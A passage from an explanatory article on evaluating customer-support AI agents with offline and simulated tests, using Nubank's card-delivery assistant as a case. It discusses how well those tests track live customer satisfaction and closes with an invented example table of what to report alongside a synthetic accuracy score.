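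*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* compares offline tests with live results for versions 0 to 10 of the bank Nubank's assistant for card delivery questions. It measures satisfaction as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. Versions 8 and 10 had offline failure rates about 20 to 25 points lower than version 0, and their satisfaction scores were about 37 points higher. Version 6 barely improved on either measure.

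The paper calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient in its text. The team had also used the offline scores to reject weak versions before any customer saw them. This was sensible, but the comparison therefore can't show whether the offline tests rejected versions that customers would have liked.

*Screen Before You Serve* compares simulated and real failure scores for four versions of the same assistant. The same LLM judges scored 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each version. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.74, but with only four versions, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. The largest error was for the worst version, which had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in real conversations. Because the same judges scored both sets, agreement between the scores can't show whether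 the judges were right.

The simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of real conversations, but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. The result also depended on the simulator. With a simpler one, which used a language model without the main simulator's detailed planning, the version that performed best in service ranked worst. A successful comparison therefore supports only the generator and prompts that the team used.

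Simulation still helped Nubank improve its assistant. Qwen3.5, a possible replacement for the assistant's language model, failed to check a card's status properly in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team reduced these failures by changing the prompt, then tested Qwen3.5 with customers. The share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no measurable change in satisfaction. This is good evidence that simulation can find faults before a live trial, but weaker evidence that it can predict a failure rate.

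To check its estimate of 83%, the furniture shop could have people mark a random sample of live conversations by the criteria it used in the test. The share of customers who weren't transferred is a poor substitute, because it includes those who gave up. Thomas and colleagues argue that the best judges are people who had the need themselves and know the subject. A short customer survey can supply some of these judgments, although those who respond may not be typical.

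### What to report with the score

Other people can judge a synthetic score only if they know how the team produced it. The following invented example shows what a useful report for the furniture shop might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Seeds | A random sample of 1,000 inquiries from all channels, with one paraphrase of each |
| Dates of the traffic samples | Seeds from May 2025 to April 2026, and real test inquiries from 1 to 14 November 2026 |
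| Generator | The model and its version, the full prompt, the temperature, and whether the model saw the article or reference answer |
| Filters | Checks for personal data, near-duplicates and fit with the reference answer, but no filter based on search results |
| Rejection rate | 280 of 1,280 paraphrases (22%), including 41% of those in the style of the search box |
| Score on synthetic inquiries | 90%, with a margin of 1.9 points |
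| Score on real inquiries | 82% of 200, with a margin of 5.3 points |
| Corrected estimate | 83%, with a margin of 4.6 points and λ = 0.5 |

Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, which here means the number of seeds as well as the number of paraphrases. *Screen Before You Serve* advises separating tests that imitate normal traffic from tests that look for particular faults, so the shop should report the results of any deliberately difficult inquiries on their own.

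The rejection rate for each style can indicate whether the filters left too few messages in that style. The dates let readers check whether the shop has changed its products or policies since customers wrote the messages.
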